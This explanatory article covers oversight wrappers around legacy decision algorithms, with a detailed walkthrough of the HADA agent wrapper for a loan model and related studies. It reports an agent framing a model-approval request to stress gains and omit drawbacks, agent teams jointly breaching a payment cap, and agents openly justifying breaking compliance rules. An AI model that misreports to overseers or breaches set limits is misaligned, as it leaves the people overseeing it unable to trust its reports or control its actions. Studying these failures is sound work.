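# Oversight wrappers that keep deployed decision algorithms aligned with organisational objectives

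## What an oversight wrapper is and where it acts

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use decision algorithms, which are procedures that take data about a case and return a decision or a number from which a decision follows. For example, a credit-scoring model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate how likely the applicant is to default, and a rule then turns the estimate into an approval or a refusal. Organisations often keep such algorithms for years, and over that time the decisions can drift away from what the organisation wants.

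An oversight wrapper is a layer of software, agents or people that an organisation places around a decision algorithm to keep its decisions in line with the organisation's objectives. It can observe, adjust, block, refer or record decisions without changing the algorithm. The algorithm inside, called the wrapped system, may be a statistical model, a set of rules, or an agent built on a large language model. A wrapped system that the organisation cannot easily rebuild or retrain is called a legacy algorithm. An organisational objective is what the organisation has decided its decisions should achieve, including the limits it will not cross.

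*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an "oversight layer" for AI agents more narrowly, as a monitoring system that detects when someone outside needs to intervene, plus an interface through which a person or a trusted program can do so. The layer needs both parts because the monitor can only report problems, and the interface's user relies on those reports to know when to act.

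### A lender with an old model

Consider an invented lender that makes loans of 1,000 euros. It earns r = 100 euros when a borrower repays and loses L = 900 euros when a borrower defaults. Years ago it bought a model that outputs p, the probability that an applicant will default. The expected profit on a loan is

(1 − p) · r − p · L = 100 − 1,000p

which is positive as long as p is below r / (r + L) = 0.10. An applicant with p = 0.08 brings in 20 euros on average, and one with p = 0.12 costs the lender 20. The arithmetic holds only for a calibrated score, one that matches observed frequency: of every hundred borrowers whom the model scores at 8 per cent, about eight must in fact default.

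### Why organisations wrap what they could rebuild

Often the organisation does not own the system. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US banking agencies, acknowledges that a vendor may withhold a model's code, data and methodology. The regulators still expect the bank to compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and note that this analysis can support an overlay or adjustment to the output. A bank in that position can correct the model's outputs but cannot retrain the model.

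Cost and lost expertise also matter, although the evidence for this is more argument than measurement. In *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, McCubbins writes that anyone judging an unfamiliar government algorithm has to deal with a programming language they may not read, code without comments, and surrounding software built for that one purpose. He is writing about overseers, but a team replacing a model whose developers have left would meet the same obstacles. Marabelli, Newell and Handunge (2021), in *The lifecycle of algorithmic decision-making systems*, add that a redesign may take longer when nobody can trace how an algorithm reaches its results.

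Changing or replacing a model can also require new validation or regulatory approval. US regulators say validation generally happens before a model is first used, so a new model means another round of validation. Under the EU regulation described in the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes*, a bank needs its supervisor's permission to calculate its capital requirements with its own credit-risk models, and must apply again before making a material change to them. The ECB (2026) cites the same regulation as its basis for granting these permissions. The permissions concern capital calculations, so they do not cover every lending model.

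An organisation that wraps a model still has to validate the wrapper, though a rule that acts on a single number is easier to check than a new model. The US agencies want banks to document, justify and evaluate the adjustments they make when customising a vendor's model. The agencies also list overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as responses to a model that no longer performs well, and a wrapper may be a stopgap until the replacement is ready.

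### Five points of action

A wrapper can act on a system's inputs, on its outputs, on its settings and versions, through referral to people, and on its records.

At the input, the wrapper checks or changes the data before the model processes it. The lender's wrapper might return an application in which someone has typed a yearly income into the monthly field. It might also withhold a field, such as the postcode, though other fields can still give the model the same information.

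At the output, the wrapper changes or blocks the model's result. It might add a safety margin to p, or block an approval that would take the lender past its total lending limit and substitute a fallback, a simpler decision that the lender already trusts. European banking guidelines, in a passage reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), similarly permit people to override both the inputs and the outputs of a rating model.

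Settings and versions are the controls that the system's owner has left adjustable, such as the approval cut-off or which release of the model runs. McCubbins argues that because algorithms never run alone, an overseer should also standardise the software around them, which stores and cleans data, schedules jobs and puts new versions into service. An overseer who controls that software can limit an algorithm's behaviour in advance and rely less on costly inspection afterwards.

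Referral sends a case to a person instead of letting the algorithm decide it. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives that person two functions. One is to catch errors. For example, a scoring system may classify an adult as too young for credit because the age was mistyped, and a clerk may notice this from the applicant's photograph. The other is to be accountable, so that somebody bears the consequences of a mistake and has a reason to prevent it. A person can be accountable without catching many errors; for example, a clerk who signs three hundred referrals a day is accountable for all of them but has probably examined very few.

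Records are the inputs, outputs, model versions and overrides that the wrapper stores for each case. Storing them does not change the decision at the time, but later scrutiny depends on them. McCubbins takes up an older distinction between "police patrols", in which an overseer inspects continually, and "fire alarms", in which the people affected complain. In both cases, the lender needs to know which model version led to each refusal, and what data it used.

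### Black-box access

Most of this requires only black-box access, which means seeing a system's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. Such access comes in degrees. If the lender can send the model invented applications, it can submit the same application twice with only the postcode changed and compare the two values of p. With only the log of past cases, it must wait for two applicants who happen to differ only in postcode. Even the direct comparison shows only whether the postcode affected the score for that application. It does not show why, or whether another field stands in for the postcode when the lender removes it.

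Access to the code would not always explain a decision. Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, repeat Jenna Burrell's distinction between three causes of opacity: the owner keeps the algorithm secret, the public lacks the technical knowledge to follow it, or the system is too large for even its programmers to understand. A contract that gives the lender access to the code removes only the secrecy. McCubbins similarly points out that a complex model's output can result from small contributions by a great many variables, so disclosing the code may still not explain a refusal satisfactorily.

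### Three ways decisions come apart from objectives

Sometimes the objective changes while the model remains accurate. Suppose the lender's board wants to win more first-time borrowers and will accept an expected loss of up to 20 euros on each such loan. The cut-off for that group should then move from 0.10 to 0.12. Because p is still accurate, a wrapper that applies the new cut-off fully corrects the decisions. *HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) describes a banking pilot that starts from a similar change, a strategic shift in business targets.

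In other cases the world changes. A large employer closes, and applicants whom the model scores at 0.08 begin to default at a rate of 0.12. The lender expects to gain 20 euros on each of these loans but now loses 20. Marabelli and colleagues describe how the automatic systems that managed supply for large distributors failed to predict the jump in demand for toilet paper, wipes and face masks in the spring of 2020. The lender can re-estimate what a score of 0.08 now means from recent outcomes, but only once enough recent loans have ended in repayment or default.

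The third source of trouble, present from the first day, is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a developer trains a model to predict in place of what the organisation cares about. Suppose the vendor trained the lender's model to predict a missed payment in the first six months. Of the borrowers with a score of 0.08, 8 per cent miss an early payment, as predicted, but 13 per cent default before the loan ends. The lender believes it earns 20 euros per loan but actually loses 30. Testing the model against its own target would not reveal the problem. Marabelli and colleagues describe a similar problem on a far larger scale at Facebook, whose algorithm was designed to keep users engaged and, by their account, polarised the electorate.

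Proxy failure and a changed world can both show up in the accounts as losses above forecast, but the loan history distinguishes them. Older loans will have performed as the scores predicted if the world has changed, whereas no cohort will have done so if the target was a proxy.

All three cases assume that the organisation has settled what it wants. Rahwan observes that putting a person in the loop works when the goal is shared and uncontested, such as landing an aircraft safely. Where several parties have a stake, the parties themselves must agree which values to trade off against each other and who bears the disadvantages before a wrapper can apply their agreement.

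### Constraining what leaves a system and changing what it computes

Chan and colleagues distinguish interventions on an AI system itself, such as further training, from technical systems outside it that shape how it interacts with the world. They compare the first to driver training, which changes the driver, and the second to traffic lights and roundabouts, which change what happens on the road regardless of what the driver has learned. They regard the two approaches as complementary.

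A calibrated score can still cost the lender money if it hides differences between applicants. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants all have p = 0.08, but the true default rate is 0.02 in one group and 0.14 in the other. The score is calibrated because the average rate is 0.08. For each pair of applicants, one from each group, lending to both yields 80 − 40 = 40 euros and lending to neither yields nothing. A model that distinguished the groups would lend only to the safer applicant and earn 80 euros. No rule based on p alone can earn that much, because p is the same for every applicant. A wrapper could make its own estimate from the application forms, but the lender would then have built a second predictive model, which would need data and validation like the original.

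One advantage of constraint is that a rule blocking every approval with p above 0.20 holds whatever the model computes, even after the vendor replaces the model with a version that nobody at the lender has examined. This works only if every decision passes through the wrapper and the rule refers only to things the wrapper can check. The wrapper can check whether p is above 0.20, but it can't enforce a rule against unfair refusals until someone defines unfairness in terms of data the wrapper receives.

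The boundary is less clear at the other points of action. Correcting an input changes the score for that case but not the model's formula. Switching to another version changes what the system computes, but only by selecting one that already exists.

### Origins

The oldest form of the practice is the override in bank credit scoring, in which a person replaces the system's decision with another. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the US regulator of national banks, reports that scoring models first appeared more than fifty years earlier and had since spread to mortgages, credit cards and small-business loans. When it announced the bulletin, the OCC (1997) warned that excessive overrides can undermine the integrity of a scoring model. A comment in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* accepted overrides by banks that wanted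 to grow one area of lending, provided they made them on a fair and equal basis. Under European guidelines, reproduced in the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, banks should use overrides as evidence about the model by monitoring how often staff override it, improving it where the number is high, and comparing its performance before and after overrides.

Computer security contributed the runtime monitor, a program that checks another program's actions against a rule as they happen.

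The idea of a general class of oversight programs comes from Amitai Etzioni, a professor at George Washington University, and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016), they proposed dividing AI into operational programs, which make decisions, and oversight programs, or "AI Guardians", which review those decisions and keep them within the law. They argued that human auditors can no longer do this unaided, because operational programs make many choices on their own, are opaque, and keep learning after release. In their leading example, a bank forbids its loan program to use race or any surrogate for it, such as zip code, but still ends up in court for refusing Black applicants whose credit scores were as good as those of white applicants it approved.

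The Etzionis gave the guardians separate jobs. A monitor would accompany a self-driving car and check that what the car learns does not lead it to break the speed limit. An auditor would look for conflicts of interest, for instance in software that steers customers towards its developer's own investments. An interrogator would establish why a program made a decision. If a bank's program called in a cancer patient's loan, the interrogator would determine whether the program had used illegally obtained medical data or had inferred the illness from purchases such as a wig. It would need more than black-box access to do this, since both routes could lead to the same decision.

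*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* answers the objection that an overseer must be cleverer than the system it oversees by comparing it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring it protects and still reliable. The comparison suits limits that a device can measure, as a breaker measures current. It suits discrimination less well, because a single refusal seldom reveals that a system discriminates. The Etzionis argued that people should have the final say over both the overseeing programs and the programs they oversee, and that each should have an off switch. Their proposal was a research agenda with no working system. Part of their case also does not apply to a legacy algorithm such as the lender's, which stopped learning when the vendor delivered it. The case for overseeing the lender's algorithm rests on its opacity and the number of decisions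 it makes.

Developers can now build such layers from language-model agents, which people can address in ordinary language. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta surround a credit-scoring model with agents for a business manager, a data scientist, an auditor, an ethics lead and a customer. In April 2026 the US agencies withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the general framework that had applied since 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The replacement is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It covers statistical models but excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as simple rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. If a bank puts language-model agents around an old scoring model, the guidance therefore covers the model but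 not the agents. For the agents, the bank has only the agencies' general advice that its own risk management should determine the controls.

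## A worked architecture: stakeholder agents around a loan model

HADA (Human-AI Agent Decision Alignment) is a design for an oversight wrapper made of language-model agents. Tapio and Leena Pitkäranta of Aalto University in Finland published it in 2025, with a prototype built around an example bank's loan model. Their demonstration follows one change in a business target from a manager's request to a customer's complaint. During this process, a questionable change passes through the wrapper into production.

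The architecture is built around getLoanDecision, a decision tree that works through a sequence of questions about a loan application to reach an approval or a refusal. Only this tree decides on loans. The language models around it take requests, look things up, open tickets and explain results.

### Agents and tools

HADA has two layers. The agent layer holds one agent for each of six roles:

- The chief credit officer sets the bank's yearly and quarterly targets.
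- The business manager turns them into KPIs for the loan model (key performance indicators, the numbers by which the bank judges whether it is meeting an objective) and approves new versions.
- The data scientist retrains and tests the model.
- The audit manager can read the full record of any decision but cannot change it.
- The value and ethics manager maintains the list of sensitive attributes and can approve or reject changes to the attributes that models use.
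- The customer applies for loans, asks for explanations and complains.

Specialists in credit risk, compliance and data science reviewed this map of roles in three workshops. Real lending also divides oversight among several people. *Human in the Loop Praxisbericht Kreditvergabe* (2025), a report on lending practice from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes separate roles for front-desk staff and risk analysts in a process that still runs mostly on fixed rules. HADA has no agent for either role.

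A seventh agent, the controller, receives every message in ordinary language, works out the sender's role and passes the task to the matching agent. It also enforces general policies, such as authentication, request limits and "ethics triggers", which prompt a review when a model uses a sensitive attribute. Because each agent mirrors one human role, the bank can trace a message or model change to the role it came from.

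The tool layer holds the loan model, the language models and ordinary services such as databases and sign-on. Each tool runs in its own container, packaged with everything it needs. The tools have standard interfaces, so the bank can replace one without rewriting the agents. The agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol and talk to each other through Google's Agent2Agent protocol. The designers concluded that these two standards handle discovery and messages but do not specify which KPI a tool serves, which values limit it or who is accountable for it. HADA records that information in catalogues and a table of responsibilities.

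### Catalogues and the decision log

The catalogues come from RAGADA, an earlier system presented in *Bridging Human and AI Decision-Making with LLMs* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2024). RAGADA has five catalogues, covering data, algorithms, decisions, business objectives and values. Their entries refer to each other. An algorithm's entry, for example, lists the data it needs, the results it returns and the objectives it serves. HADA adds a catalogue of model versions. It also marks some data attributes as sensitive, which produces the bank's watch list.

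For each decision, the decision log stores the model version, the applicant's attribute values, the policy in force and the outcome. If an auditor asks why the bank refused a loan in March, the log identifies the version that ran that day. That version's entry lists the attributes it used, and the algorithm's entry records the target the data scientist was trying to meet.

The credit officer sets targets each year, together with a statement of how much risk the bank accepts. Each quarter, the managers turn the targets into KPIs and may shift weight between them, for instance from winning customers to limiting expected losses. Every week or day, the business manager reviews the KPIs, the data scientist releases fixes, the auditor samples decisions from the log and the ethics manager inspects the watch list.

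### Who answers for what

HADA assigns duties with a RACI table, a common tool in project management. The letters stand for responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted (gives advice) and informed (receives notice).

| Activity | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting quarterly targets | Credit officer | Credit officer | None | Business manager, data scientist, auditor, ethics manager, HADA |
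| Setting the model's target | Credit officer | Business manager | None | Data scientist, HADA |
| Optimising the model | Data scientist | Data scientist | Business manager | Credit officer, HADA |
| Approving deployment | Business manager | Business manager | Data scientist, HADA | Credit officer, auditor, ethics manager |
| Deciding a single loan | Business manager | HADA | Customer | None |
| Auditing a single loan | Auditor | Auditor | Data scientist, HADA | Credit officer, business manager, ethics manager, customer |
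| Handling an ethics concern | Ethics manager | Ethics manager | Data scientist, HADA | Credit officer, business manager, auditor |
| Creating tickets | HADA | HADA | Business manager, data scientist, auditor, ethics manager | Credit officer, customer |

The designers offer this allocation as an example for each organisation to adapt. It does not fit well with their list of privileges. Under the list, the ethics manager can approve or reject attribute changes, but under the table the ethics manager is only informed of a deployment, even one that adds an attribute. The list also gives the credit officer the final sign-off on new deployments, while the table gives it to the business manager. A bank that adopted HADA would have to decide whether to follow the list or the table.

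The last row makes a piece of software accountable for its own work, but software cannot bear the consequences of a mistake the way Rahwan's person in the loop does. If the controller sends a ticket to the wrong team, no person in the table is accountable for the error.

### The demonstration

The bank's leadership decides to stop favouring new customers and to minimise credit losses. The business manager passes this on to the controller, which records the new target and opens a ticket for the data scientists to develop a model that fits it. At this stage only the target on file has changed, and the old tree, version 1.0, still decides every loan.

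The data scientist then announces version 1.1, which adds the applicant's ZIP code (the American postcode) and lowered expected losses in offline tests. The data scientist asks the controller to highlight the gain in the approval request to speed up the sign-off, and the controller does so. The request gives the business manager a choice between immediate deployment and further manual checks. It includes the ZIP code and the lower losses, but not the size of the reduction or any drawback. She replies that the bank has to act fast, and approves.

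Next, a customer who earns $4,100 a month applies for a $14,000 loan to replace his car. The controller reads back the details the bank already holds, including his ZIP code, and asks for the rest. The model approves the loan. Afterwards, a customer notices in the paperwork that the ZIP code counted towards the approval, and objects that it can be a proxy for income or membership of a demographic group.

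The controller replies that the bank keeps a list of sensitive attributes. Its twelve entries include gender, religion, age and ethnic origin, but not ZIP code. The controller opens an ethics ticket, then proposes to the ethics manager adding ZIP code to the list, so that any future use triggers a review, and removing it from the model. The ethics manager agrees to both, and the controller opens a ticket for the data scientists to retrain the tree.

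The dialogue ends with that ticket, although the evaluation adds that later versions omitted ZIP code. In both rounds, the wrapper passed on a request and recorded it, but people had to do the retraining. Meanwhile, version 1.1 would stay in use for loan decisions. The bank could have returned to version 1.0 the same day, since the design lets managers swap versions without touching code. Nobody in the script proposes this, which would have meant giving up the reduction in losses for a while.

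### How ZIP code reached production

An ethics trigger of this kind is a comparison of two lists. Write N for the attributes that a new version adds and W for the watch list. The trigger calls for a review if

N ∩ W ≠ ∅

that is, if at least one new attribute is on the list. For version 1.1, N contained only ZIP code and W contained twelve other attributes, so the check found no overlap. It worked exactly as designed. A watch list can only catch attributes that somebody has already thought of.

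A stricter rule would require a review whenever N is not empty, whatever the attribute. This rule would have stopped version 1.1 before deployment, and it roughly follows from the ethics manager's power over attribute changes. But the ethics manager would also have to review every harmless addition, and a data scientist who tests new attributes every week could produce many of them.

The controller could also have raised the problem earlier. Its reply to the customer includes the argument against ZIP codes, that they can correlate with socio-economic status, but the approval step does not require an argument against each new attribute. A bank could add that requirement, though it would then depend on the quality of the language model's arguments. The dialogues are scripted, so they do not show how reliably a model would raise the objection unprompted.

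That left the customer as the only check. This is McCubbins's fire-alarm oversight, and it worked here because the paperwork listed the attributes and a customer read it. But that customer had got his loan. Applicants harmed by the use of ZIP code would mostly have been refused, and they could object only if the bank told them what had counted against them.

The hypothetical lender in the previous section could have met the new target with less risk by lowering its cut-off for first-time borrowers from 0.12 back to 0.10, without adding any attributes to the model. But a lower cut-off means fewer loans. The data scientist looked for new attributes because a model that better separates good borrowers from bad can reduce losses without cutting loan volume.

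### Why deleting an attribute is not enough

RAGADA handles the same complaint differently. When the compliance manager asks to remove ZIP code, the system filters it out of the existing model's inputs, records the change, and offers a ticket for the data scientists to study the effect. It has no authority to retrain the model. A filter is quick to add and suits a legacy algorithm, but the model was trained to use the missing value. In HADA, the data scientists train a new tree without the attribute. Neither method removes other attributes that carry the same information.

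Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 from a northern district and 500 from a southern one. Northern applicants default with probability 0.12 and southern applicants with probability 0.06, and income does not affect the probability of default within either district. The north has 400 low-income applicants and the south has 100. A model with access to the postcode scores everyone correctly. At the cut-off of 0.10 it refuses all the northern applicants and accepts all the southern ones, and the lender earns 500 × 40 = 20,000 euros.

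Now the lender removes the postcode and has the model retrained. Of the 500 applicants with a low income, 80 per cent are northerners, so the new model gives all of them

0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.108

and refuses them. The others get 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.072, and the model accepts them. Income, which had no effect of its own, now does part of the postcode's work.

| Treatment of the postcode | Refused, north | Refused, south | Expected profit (euros) |
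|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses it | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 20,000 |
| Model retrained without it | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 14,000 |
| Old model, filter enters "south" for everyone | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 10,000 |
| Old model, filter enters "north" for everyone | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 0 |

Retraining narrowed the gap between the districts from 100 percentage points to 60, but it was unfair to the 100 low-income southerners, whom the model now refuses even though their risk is only 0.06. The filter closes the gap completely in this example because the old model used only the postcode. However, the filtered scores are no longer calibrated, and the result depends on which value the filter substitutes for the postcode. In a realistic model, income and other attributes correlated with the postcode would also contribute to the score, and a filter would not remove their effect.

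Although the lender withholds the postcode from the model, it has to keep it in its records for testing. Without it, the lender cannot compare refusals by district to see how much of the gap remains, or check how well the other attributes predict the postcode. In this example, guessing "north" for every applicant with a low income and "south" for everyone else is right in 800 cases out of 1,000.

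Even without the ZIP code, HADA's retrained decision tree is likely to treat areas differently, because income remains in the data and is highly correlated with ZIP code. HADA's designers created that correlation when they added ZIP codes to a public dataset. The HADA paper reports no test of whether the retrained tree treats areas differently. Some remaining difference may be acceptable, since income is usually relevant to repayment in real lending, and the bank has to decide which differences it will tolerate.

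### Gender and the training data

Gender is on the bank's watch list and is the first item the controller reads back to the customer when he applies. The tree may not use it, because training selects the attributes on which a tree branches, and a bank can collect an attribute that never affects a decision. Being on the list triggers a review rather than a ban. Still, the wrapper asks the applicant to confirm a sensitive attribute just before it runs the credit assessment, and the dialogue gives no reason for collecting it.

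The attribute probably comes from the public data. HADA's designers trained their trees on 614 anonymised loan applications with 13 attributes from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website. Baselight's *eligibility prediction for loan* describes what appears to be the same data, with 614 rows and 13 columns, including gender. Place of residence is given only as urban, semi-urban or rural. OpenML, another repository, lists a matching set.

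The outcome to predict in this data is whether the lender approved the loan, and there is no record of repayment. If HADA's trees learned from the approval column, they learned to imitate past approvals, including any unfair ones, which is a proxy target of the kind described in the previous section. The data could not then support the claim that adding the ZIP code lowers credit losses, because estimating losses requires knowing who defaulted. The designers do not explain how they arrived at that claim. This hardly affects the demonstration, which only needs a plausible reason to add the attribute, but it would be a serious problem for a bank that took the claimed improvement as a finding.

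### What the evaluation tested

The designers evaluated HADA in 36 simulated dialogues, derived from the user stories and business requirements, with agents standing in for six stakeholders. The loan model returned valid responses throughout. The designers also inspected the logs to check that each decision left a complete record. The business manager, data scientist, customer and ethics manager speak in the published dialogues, but the credit officer and auditor do not.

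From this they report complete coverage of six objectives, including conversational control, alignment with values and auditability. An objective counts as covered if at least one scripted scenario exhibited it, so coverage does not measure how often the system would succeed. The objectives also differ between the description of the architecture and the evaluation. The first changes from KPI alignment to conversational control, and the third from auditability to the integration of separate tools.

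Some of HADA's claims go well beyond its tests. HADA claims in its summary to have evidence that stakeholder agents improve accuracy and ethical compliance in real decision pipelines, but its evaluation includes no measurements of accuracy, credit loss or fairness, with or without the wrapper. The summary also refers to thousands of agents, whereas the prototype had one fully working tool. The designers infer from the protocols and containers that the system would scale. They demonstrated the more modest result that one can connect the parts, route a request to the right role, and reconstruct afterwards which version decided a loan and on what data.

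They acknowledge most of this. They call the evaluation formative, intended to guide further work, and accept that scripted scenarios and a single dataset limit how far the results generalise. They tested only two kinds of misalignment, one with a business target and one with a value. Scalability still needs stress tests, and user experience still needs validation. They propose future work on automating the alignment of models with changed objectives, which data scientists carry out in the demonstration.

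The earlier evaluation of RAGADA had similar limits. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta reported that it outperformed other configurations of OpenAI's models, but they used their own user stories because they knew of no standard benchmark. As of October 2026, there appear to be no public reports of an independent replication of HADA or of a bank running it.

### Related designs and tests

*An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes* (Quirini, Guerra and Mariani, 2025), written from the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena and the credit bureau Experian, proposes using a language model to check individual credit decisions. A conventional system still approves, rejects or refers each application. A second layer then retrieves the relevant internal policies and regulations, and the language model checks the decision against them. HADA's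 demonstration focuses on changes to the model and on complaints, so a bad decision by an approved version goes through unless somebody objects. Checking every decision could catch it sooner, but only if one of the retrieved documents covers the problem. Without a rule on ZIP codes, this layer would have missed the same problem that the watch list missed.

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had agents in such roles make the loan decisions themselves. Four language-model agents, acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, assessed 5,760 synthetic credit applications. The agents spoke in turn and the last one decided. The researchers ran all 24 possible orders with the same instructions. With the smallest model, approval rates ranged from 67 per cent to above 95 per cent depending on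 the order alone. Approvals were highest when the data scientist spoke first and lowest when the risk manager did. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Elsewhere it gives a range of 59 percentage points for small models, and either 14 or more than 21 points for large ones.

Larger models agreed with each other in over 99.9 per cent of cases and almost never corrected an earlier agent's error. When the agents judged each case separately and another language model combined their votes, order no longer affected the results. With the smallest model, however, this arrangement approved about 98 per cent of all applications, including 95 per cent of those from applicants with low credit standing. A 70-billion-parameter model did better, approving 75 per cent of the low-credit group and 90 per cent of the high-credit group.

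In HADA, a decision tree decides the loans, so the order in which agents speak cannot change an applicant's result. That order could matter if a bank let agents approve new versions of the model on behalf of their managers. In the demonstration, the data scientist frames the change first and the ethics manager hears of it last, after deployment. Bajaj and colleagues studied loan applications, not model approvals, so their figures do not carry over directly, but they give a bank reason to try several orders before relying on one.

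## Turning organisational objectives into rules a wrapper can apply

An organisation usually states its objectives in words, but a wrapper can apply only numbers and tests. An aim therefore becomes a KPI, which then becomes a weight, a limit or a forbidden action. In HADA's demonstration, for example, the aim was to minimise credit losses.

If a bank's KPI is to minimise credit losses, a program that optimised the KPI alone would refuse every applicant, since a lender without loans has no defaults. The bank also wants to stay in business, which requires lending, but the KPI does not include that objective.

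### Adding a floor or a weight

The lender can rule out this solution with a volume floor, which requires it to make at least a given number of loans. Or it can give losses a weight k and approve a loan when

(1 − p) · r − k · p · L

is positive. With k = 1 this is the expected profit. The weight expresses how many euros of income the lender would give up to avoid one euro of expected loss. For an applicant with p = 0.08, raising k from 1 to 2 lowers the result from 20 to 92 − 144 = −52, so the more cautious lender refuses. A lender might set k above 1 because heavy losses would endanger its capital. The board's readiness to lose up to 20 euros on a first-time borrower amounts to a k of about 0.81 for that group.

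Suppose 1,000 people apply: 400 with p = 0.02, 300 with 0.06, 200 with 0.09 and 100 with 0.15.

| Rule | Loans | Expected credit loss (euros) | Expected profit (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise losses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimise losses, with at least 500 loans | 500 | 12,600 | 36,000 |
| Weight k = 2 | 400 | 7,200 | 32,000 |
| Weight k = 1.5 | 700 | 23,400 | 44,000 |
| Weight k = 1 | 900 | 39,600 | 46,000 |

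Moving from k = 1 to k = 1.5 costs 2,000 euros of profit and avoids 16,200 euros of credit losses. A board can judge that trade-off more easily than it can choose a value of k directly. If a recession raises every applicant's risk, a floor of 500 still forces the lender to make 500 loans, while a weight lets lending shrink, possibly to nothing.

### What each step leaves out

A KPI leaves out the organisation's reason for pursuing an objective. A lender may want to reduce loan losses to protect its capital, or to spare borrowers the consequences of default. Insurance against defaults would protect the capital and improve the KPI but do nothing for the borrowers. A quarterly figure also excludes loans that will default next year.

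Weighting objectives against each other sets no absolute limits, because a large enough gain can outweigh any harm. A lender can accept this when trading income against losses, but not when trading income against obeying the law.

A limit holds regardless of the gain, but its effect depends on what it applies to. Suppose the lender caps the average default rate of its loans at 5 per cent. The 900 safest applicants in the example above have an average default rate of 4.9 per cent, which leaves room for ten loans at p = 0.15, each with an expected loss of 50 euros. Staff whose KPI is loan volume would have a reason to make them. A limit on each loan would stop this but would not control the total. *EAIR* (2026), a study of teams of language-model agents in simulated companies, includes a test with a cap on payments. The teams exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, several agents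 made payments that were each permitted but together exceeded the cap. In about two-thirds of the 48 runs, the agent whose payment crossed the cap could already see the earlier total. Only one run contained an explicit acknowledgement of the cap.

A ban is the simplest kind of rule to state, but a wrapper cannot apply a ban on loans to relatives of staff, for example, if the application form has no question about relatives. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied such cases, in which an action looks proper but breaks a company policy because of a fact the agent cannot see. Their enforcement program was 93 per cent accurate once it had access to the missing facts, though it remained weaker on some types of violation.

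Language-model agents can also treat a limit as one more factor to weigh. In the purchasing tasks of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), certain signals from the institution led agents to weigh a compliance rule against the benefits of breaking it, and they openly justified their violations. A rule that exists only in an agent's instructions may therefore constrain the agent less than its wording suggests.

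### Combining the interests of several parties

The lender's shareholders, applicants and regulators want different things, and a rule has to combine their interests. For example, suppose two parties have equal weight and there are two options, with each party's benefit measured from 0 to 1. Option A gives one party 0.9 and the other 0.2, and option B gives both 0.5.

A weighted sum multiplies each party's benefit by that party's weight and adds the results, which puts A ahead of B by 0.55 to 0.50. A hard constraint first removes every option that leaves any party below a minimum. With a minimum of 0.3, only B remains. A priority order ranks options by one party's benefit and uses the other's only to break ties, so the choice between A and B depends on which party comes first. Exact ties are rare when benefits are finely graded, so the second party has almost no influence unless the organisation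 treats small differences as ties.

Economists often use a more general formula with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

U = (Σ wᵢ uᵢˢ)^(1/s)

Here uᵢ is the benefit to party i, wᵢ is that party's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The number s determines how far one party's gain can make up for another's loss.

| Value of s | What the formula becomes | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
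| 1 | Weighted sum | 0.55 | 0.50 | A |
| Towards 0 | Weighted product (Cobb–Douglas) | 0.42 | 0.50 | B |
| Towards minus infinity | Benefit of the worst-off party | 0.20 | 0.50 | B |

The options tie at s of about 0.6. Loan data cannot determine whether the lender should set s above or below 0.6, because the choice depends on how much inequality between the parties it will accept, a value judgement that a wrapper can apply but not make. The formula also needs the benefits on a common scale, so somebody must first decide how a refused applicant's disappointment compares with a shareholder's 20 euros.

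### Teaching the weights to a language model

Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, tested whether a language model can learn such a formula. They invented a firm whose manager sets output, wages and spending on pollution control. These choices affect shareholders, employees, customers and society. A wage rise, for example, moves money from shareholders to employees and does not affect customers or society. They used this model to generate 1,000 scenarios, each with two to five options and the exact effect of each option on all four groups.

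The manager was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Foster and Rawski recorded its choices and estimated the weights and s that best explained them. They did this first without guidance, then with prompts that described the firm as profit-maximising, balanced or non-profit. Finally, they trained three versions on 10,000 scenarios each, rewarding the choice that the intended formula ranked highest, and tested them on 1,000 new scenarios.

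| Version | Shareholders | Employees | Customers | Society | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, measured | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Profit-maximising, intended | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Profit-maximising, measured | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Balanced, intended | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Balanced, measured | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Non-profit, intended | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
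| Non-profit, measured | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.91 |

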